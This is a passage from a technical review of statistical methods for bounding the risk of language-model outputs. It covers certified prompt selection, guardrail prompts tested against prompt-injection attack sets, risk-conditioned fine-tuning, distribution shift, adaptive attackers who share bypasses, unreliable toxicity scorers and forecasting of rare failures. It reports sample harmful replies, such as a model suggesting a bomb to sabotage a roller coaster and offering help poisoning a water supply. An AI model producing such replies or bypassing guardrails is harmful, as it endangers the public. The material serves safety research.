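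Zollo and colleagues also show the reply at the 92.5th percentile of toxicity under each prompt. It was a suggestion to sabotage a roller coaster with a bomb under the prompt that failed, and a harmless definition of a honky-tonk under the one that passed. Because these replies answer different questions, it is fairer to compare the two prompts on the roller coaster question. The selected prompt led the model to refuse that question, though this is only one example.

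In the medical task, the loss was one minus the ROUGE-L score. The prompt with the best average score had more unequal losses than the best prompt that met the Gini limit. Zollo and colleagues present this as a trade-off between quality and equality. Part of the trade-off may be arithmetic, since any prompt with a mean loss of at least 0.67 has a Gini coefficient of at most 0.33.

### Guardrail prompts on newer models

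Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, ran the same kind of selection on two newer models, gpt-4o-mini and gpt-5.4-mini. Each model served as a guardrail, a filter that decides whether to block a text. Risk was the share of attacks the guardrail missed, and usefulness was the share of harmless texts it let through. An optimiser wrote 20 prompts using only training data. Each prompt then had to pass a binomial test on separate data at the 0.005 level (δ = 0.10 divided by 20).

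The team tried risk limits of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on two sets of prompt-injection attacks, which are texts that try to override a model's instructions. Whenever a prompt passed, its missed-attack rate on the test data was within the limit. On the larger set, BIPIA, with gpt-4o-mini and a limit of 0.1, the selected prompt missed 6% of attacks and let through 84% of harmless texts. A prompt from the same optimiser, chosen for average accuracy alone, let through 90% of harmless texts but missed 33% of attacks. These results support the selection procedure and the correction for several prompts, but they do not test the tail or inequality bounds because the risk here is a mean.

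Jawad and colleagues also calculated how much usefulness can be lost in the final choice of prompt. For 20 prompts and the 897 harmless validation texts in BIPIA, their formula implies with 95% confidence that the percentage of harmless texts the selected prompt lets through is at most about 12 points lower than for the best prompt that passed.

### When no prompt passes

Prompt Risk Control returns an empty set if no prompt's bound is below α. This happened in 4 of the 12 combinations of model, data and limit that Jawad and colleagues tried. An empty set does not prove that every prompt is too risky, because there may be too little data to show that a prompt meets the limit. The smaller dataset, Deepset, had only 149 attacks for validation. At a limit of 0.1, a single prompt tested at δ = 0.10 could have missed up to 9 of them and passed, but with 20 candidates, each could miss at most 5.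 No prompt passed for either model.

In other cases the candidate prompts themselves are too weak. BIPIA had 903 attacks for validation, yet no prompt for gpt-5.4-mini passed at a limit of 0.1 or 0.2. More data would hardly help if the optimiser keeps writing prompts that miss too many attacks. Jawad and colleagues therefore built a second method, CRISP, which rewrites prompts in response to their certification results. It computes a bound from the training data, then checks it against the validation data. If the validation data support the bound, the search receives only that confirmation. Otherwise, it receives a rounded estimate and uses up part of a fixed budget. The idea comes from the reusable holdout, which Toniann Pitassi, one of Zemel's co-authors, helped develop in 2015.

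CRISP found a prompt in all 12 combinations. On 50 fresh splits of BIPIA, with gpt-4o-mini as the guardrail, every prompt it returned stayed within the limit. Some of its prompts blocked many harmless texts, though. At a limit of 0.1 with gpt-4o-mini, its prompt missed only 2% of BIPIA attacks but blocked 42% of harmless texts.

Zollo and colleagues had a related problem when they summarised news articles from CNN/Daily Mail and XSum with Llama 2 7B. The ROUGE-L scores were only about 0.15 to 0.20, so typical losses were about 0.80 to 0.85. The bounds, especially those on the tail, were too close to the maximum of 1 to be informative. The researchers suggest that an organisation in this position should improve the model before deploying it. The metric may also be part of the problem, since ROUGE gives low scores to good summaries that use different words from the reference summary.

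### Training a model to avoid bad outcomes

Prompt selection can find a good prompt only if the list contains one. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* fine-tunes the model instead. Ordinary training from human feedback raises the average score that a reward model gives to replies. The risk-conditioned version raises the average score of the worst replies to each query. The user sets what share of replies counts as worst, and the model receives this share as an input, so one trained model can be more or less cautious.

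The main tests used Pythia-70M, a very small language model. At a share of 20%, a value not used in training, the worst replies had an average harmlessness score of 8.54, compared with 8.58 for a model trained for that share alone. Stating the desired share in the prompt of an untrained model gave a score of only 0.98.

The method's theorems show that training converges to a stationary point, where small changes no longer improve the objective, and that performance at new settings stays close to the best achievable if training covers nearby settings well. Unlike Prompt Risk Control's guarantees, they do not provide a bound on the trained model's risk in use that holds with a stated probability.

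Risk-conditioned training also differs in that it averages the loss on each query's worst replies over all queries, while Prompt Risk Control can bound the worst results across all queries. A model could therefore do well by the training objective and still fail the same small group of users every time. Suppose that 5% of queries always lead to a loss of 1 and the others always to 0. Averaging each query's worst replies gives 0.05, but CVaR at β = 0.9 over the whole population is 0.5.

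A developer can combine training with Prompt Risk Control, because the method needs only a model's outputs. The developer would use several caution settings of the trained model as candidates and compute a bound for each from fresh validation data. Training would make it more likely that a candidate passes, but the guarantee would come from the validation data.

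## What the guarantee leaves uncovered

The bounds in the previous sections hold only if the validation examples are an i.i.d. sample of the queries the model will receive, and they limit only the loss that the developer chose to measure. Even if the sample is i.i.d. and the loss is well chosen, the guarantee applies to the population as a whole rather than to each person in it, and it cannot rule out failures much rarer than one in n, where n is the number of validation examples.

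### When the queries change

Zollo and colleagues extend their method to covariate shift, where the mix of queries changes but the expected loss on any given query stays the same. In their example, a hospital wants a language model to summarise doctors' notes. It has notes with human-written summaries from another hospital, but its own recent notes have no summaries, and the season has changed the mix of diagnoses. If the loss is an automatic toxicity score, the expected loss on a given query stays the same as long as nobody alters the model, the prompt or the scorer. If the loss measures summary quality, the expected loss might change, because the two hospitals may differ in what they consider a good summary.

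The method first estimates an importance weight for each scored example. The weight is how many times more common that kind of query is in the new population than in the old one. The method trains a classifier to distinguish queries from the two populations, then uses its output to compute a range for each weight. With probability at least 1 − δ_w, every true weight lies within its range. The method uses the midpoint of each range as its estimate.

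The second step, rejection sampling, randomly discards scored examples so that the rest resemble the new population. It keeps each example with probability equal to its weight divided by b, where b is at least as large as the largest weight. Suppose flu accounts for 10% of the other hospital's notes and 30% of the hospital's own. A flu note then has a weight of 3, and any other note has a weight of about 0.78. With 3,000 scored notes and b = 3, the method keeps all 300 flu notes and about 700 of the other 2,700. The remaining notes match the hospital's own share of flu cases, but they make up only about a third of the validation set.

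From the remaining examples, the developer builds the usual staircase G, a lower bound on the loss CDF. Because the weights are only estimates, the method then lowers G. If ε is the width of the widest range, the bound on the loss CDF F of the new population is

F(x) ≥ max{ G(x) − ε/(1 − ε), 0 }, with probability at least 1 − δ − δ_w.

The printed formula has a minimum where Zollo and colleagues must mean the maximum, since with a minimum the bound would never rise above 0 and would be useless. Their correction is also larger than necessary. The midpoint of a range is at most ε/2 from the true weight, and with that distance their proof gives a correction of ε/(2 − ε), less than half the size of theirs.

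Lowering the staircase by a constant weakens the bounds most at the top, as it did with the constant-width band. The 90th percentile can be bounded only if the lowered staircase still reaches 0.9, which requires ε to be below 1/11, or about 0.09, however many scored examples there are. For the flu notes, the range would have to be roughly 2.96 to 3.04. The median requires only that ε be below 1/3.

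Zollo and colleagues tested the extension on the median toxicity of replies under one prompt. They used 40,000 scored examples from ordinary chats and 38,961 unscored hostile queries, which people had written to provoke harmful replies. With δ and δ_w both at 0.05, the confidence level was 90%. The bound computed from the ordinary chats alone was 0.00078, which failed because the actual median on held-out hostile queries was 0.00083. The corrected bound of 0.01541 held, but it was about 19 times the actual median.

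This is a single test, and it does not show how the correction performs in the tail. It also simulates a shortage of scores that the team did not face. The toxicity scorer was automatic, so the team could have run the model on the hostile queries and scored the replies directly. With 10,000 scores, even the constant-width band would bound the median by the 5,123rd smallest, without any weights to estimate. The extension is more useful when each score requires an expert.

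The ranges for the weights also depend on the assumption that the density of queries varies smoothly, within a limit the user must supply, so the extension is not fully distribution-free. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, give a reason to think that some such assumption is unavoidable. They study systems that must answer at least a set share of questions while keeping the error rate among the answers within a limit. They prove that if the developer knows only an upper limit on the weights, no amount of data lets a method match what is possible with known weights across all shifts within that limit. In 1,024 simulated cases, their method certified 583 when it had the true weights and 8 when it had to estimate them, and none of those certificates was wrong.

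Large weights widen the margin for sampling error even when the developer knows them. In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), the margin grows in proportion to the largest weight. Capping the weights reduces the margin but generally biases the estimate. The occupancy method of Shi and colleagues has no version for shifted data yet.

### Attackers who adapt

The correction for covariate shift requires a sample of the queries the model will face, but nobody has a sample of attacks that will be invented after release. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial attacks are by nature hard to anticipate. Attackers can see the model's replies, keep the wordings that work and share them. If one hostile query in 10,000 gets past the safeguards and someone posts it online, it could soon make up a tenth of all hostile queries, so its weight in the correction would be 1,000.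 Reweighting the red team's data can't account for that query if the red team never wrote it.

Attackers are likely to find a way around a system's safeguards. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025 after two years of testing, every system tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass.

Li, Chen and colleagues, including Zhun Deng, offer a partial answer for populations that react to a model in *Performative Risk Control* (2025). Their example is a bank whose lending policy changes how people spend, which changes the data the bank uses to predict defaults. The bank starts with its most cautious threshold, measures the losses, and relaxes the threshold in steps. Before each step, it adds a second margin to the usual one for sampling error. This margin is the size of the step multiplied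 by τ, an assumed limit on how strongly a change in the threshold shifts the losses. The bank has to choose τ from its knowledge of the field. Such a limit is plausible for borrowers, who change their habits gradually, but much less so for attackers, who can spread a new trick in a day even if the threshold doesn't change.

### A score that misses the harm

A bound on toxicity scores is only as informative as the scores. In the chat experiment, Zollo and colleagues used Detoxify, a classifier that rates a text for qualities such as obscenity, threats and insults. They applied it only to the chatbot's replies. In one sample output, the model responded to a question about the best way to poison a large water supply by politely offering help and asking what kind of poisoning the user had in mind. That reply contains no insult or obscenity, so it could receive a low score. The very low median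 on hostile queries may therefore partly reflect polite wording. Zollo and colleagues list accurate scoring among the conditions for their guarantees to be useful.

One remedy is to treat human ratings as the true loss and use the machine score only as a filter, as Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) do in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*. For each validation prompt, the model generates candidate replies and people rate every one. The filter keeps the replies whose machine score is below a threshold, and the loss is the worst human rating among them. If it keeps none, the model declines to answer and the loss is 0. Raising the threshold never removes a reply, so it never lowers the loss. The developer picks the highest threshold such that the risk bound is at most α at that threshold and at every lower one.

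In use, the model writes replies until one passes the filter. The guarantee still holds if the machine score is poor, but the threshold must then be stricter, so the model writes more replies before one passes.

Chen and colleagues bound the risk using an L-statistic, a weighted average of the sorted losses. For CVaR, this is roughly the average of the worst validation losses. At δ = 0.05, the upper bound is this estimate plus 1.645 standard errors. This bound is tighter than Berk-Jones because it targets a single risk, but it treats the estimate as normally distributed, which is only approximately true. Chen and colleagues describe their guarantees as finite-sample, but they prove the 1 − δ probability only in the limit as n grows. Their theorem also assumes a continuous loss distribution, although every refusal has a loss of exactly 0.

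A developer with few ratings can keep the filter and replace the L-statistic with a Berk-Jones bound, which restores the finite-sample guarantee but rejects more replies. The experiments used no new human ratings, so whether the filter captures human judgement is still untested. Scores from the original Detoxify model replaced human ratings, and versions of the model retrained on biased data supplied the machine scores. Here too, Detoxify was given the replies without the prompts.

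Human ratings are expensive, so Deng, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *QuEst*, combine a few trusted scores with many scores from a model. Zemel is the last author. Their estimate of a quantile-based risk is

R(trusted scores) + λ × [ R(model scores, large set) − R(model scores, small set) ],

where the small set consists of the examples that also have trusted scores. Suppose that CVaR is 0.30 by the trusted scores, while by the model's scores it is 0.22 on the small set and 0.25 on the large one. The small set then appears to be easier than average, and with λ = 1 the estimate rises to 0.33. The method chooses λ to minimise the estimated variance, so it largely ignores a model whose scores do not track the trusted ones.

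On data about gene activity, the team estimated the average for the most active 20% of genes. With 100 measured values and 2,000 predictions, QuEst roughly halved both the error and the width of the confidence interval compared with using the measured values alone. Most of this advantage was gone with about 1,000 measured values. The intervals rely on a central limit theorem, so their confidence level is approximate, although it held up in the experiments. In the test on chatbot toxicity, the trusted scores came from a larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, and the predictions came from the 8B version. The test shows that QuEst can approximate the larger model's scores with less computation, but those scores may be wrong about what is harmful.

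When each reply either passes or fails, *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI judge's measured error rates to correct for its mistakes. If the judge flags 90% of bad replies and 10% of good ones, a model with a true failure rate of 5% will have 14% of its replies flagged. A model is certified as failing less than 5% of the time only if its flagged share is below 14% by a margin that allows for uncertainty about the judge's error rates. Feng and colleagues also promise finite-sample control, but their theorem includes an error term that shrinks only as the datasets grow. They acknowledge that the approximation may be poor for rare failures.

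### The people above the percentile

In a million replies, a limit on the 92.5th percentile leaves up to 75,000 uncovered. The bound does not show who receives them. The bad replies could be scattered among all users, or they could all go to people who write in one dialect or ask about one illness. Zollo and colleagues state that their guarantees do not cover each individual, and they suggest future work on identifying people whose replies are likely to exceed the limit.

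Adding a CVaR limit reduces the problem. If the average loss in the worst 7.5% of replies is at most 0.2, no more than 1.5% of all replies, or 15,000 in a million, can have a loss of 1. The limit still does not show who receives those replies. Separate bounds for each group would help, but a small group may not supply enough data. In a validation set of 3,500, a group that makes up 1% of users contributes about 35 examples, and bounding its 92.5th-percentile loss at δ = 0.05 takes at least 39.

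### Failures too rare to appear

The figure of 39 comes from using the largest validation loss as the bound. For a continuous loss, this bound fails only if all n losses are below the true β-quantile, which happens with probability βⁿ. A valid bound therefore requires βⁿ ≤ δ, or n ≥ ln δ / ln β. The table gives the minimum n at δ = 0.05, for one prompt and for 20 prompts with a Bonferroni correction.

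| Quantile β | Replies above it, per million | Examples for one prompt | Examples per prompt, 20 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.925 | 75,000 | 39 | 77 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 2,995 | 5,989 |
| 0.99999 | 10 | about 300,000 | about 600,000 |

These minimums assume that even the worst validation loss is acceptable. If one of the 300,000 examples is a serious failure, the bound is as high as that failure's loss. To get a bound below that loss, the developer must use the second-largest loss, which takes about 474,000 examples. No distribution-free method can work with far fewer than 300,000, because a model that fails once in 100,000 replies has a more than 5% chance of producing 290,000 good ones in a row.

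To go further, a developer has to assume something about the shape of the tail. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the probability that a given query will produce a harmful reply. That probability can be informative even if every reply seen so far was harmless. After a logarithmic transformation, the highest probabilities tend to follow a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. The method fits a line to the ten highest and extends it to the number of queries expected in use.

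The team tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. Across evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, the forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time. These estimates are useful, but they come with no stated failure probability and assume that the evaluation queries come from the same distribution as the deployment queries.

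A random split of one dataset satisfies that assumption by design. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts after such a split of 7,725 queries, made up of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. The evaluation set held 30% of the queries, so almost every request would have had paraphrases on both sides of the split. The test therefore gives little evidence about kinds of request that the evaluation set lacks.

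Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) examine that harder case in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a harmful request, a test set of a million will probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion prompts in use will contain about a hundred. A line fitted to the ordinary prompts then does not describe the rare ones that cause the failure. They defined risk as the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word, and on real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

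To fix this, they fine-tune the model so that its worst cases follow the line. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, fine-tuning reduced the squared forecast error on new prompts by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, with a gentler form of training and a small model, the error fell by a median factor of 3.3.
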